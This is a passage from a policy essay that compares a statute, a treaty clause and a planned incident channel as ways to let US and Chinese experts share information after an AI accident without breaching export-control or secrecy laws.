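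**A statute** would be harder to remove. Congress would need to amend at least two laws, the 2018 act on export controls and IEEPA. A definition written in 2027 might not fit the models of 2030, because AI changes much faster than legislation. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting a purpose, such as preventing a dangerous failure, rather than a list of techniques. Winning the vote would be harder than writing the definition, since the House has recently voted to extend export controls over AI. Congress might also add an exception for hostilities, as it did for food and medicine in 2000, which would remove the protection when it was most needed.

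**A treaty clause** is the only one of the four that could also bind Beijing. An American rule can't give a Chinese engineer permission to travel or protect the engineer from a charge of revealing secrets. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and it is hard to imagine a general treaty on AI cooperation with China getting them. The president could make a narrower executive agreement alone, but a later president could abandon it, and it would not override the export-control statute.

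The planned incident channel may be a more realistic place for such a clause. Each government could name technical experts in advance, including some from companies, and promise that they may answer the other side's questions after an accident without breaking its own export or secrecy laws. Washington would have to issue the necessary licenses beforehand, and Beijing would have to approve what its engineers may disclose. Either government could still order its experts not to answer, but the experts would not have to apply for permission during the accident.
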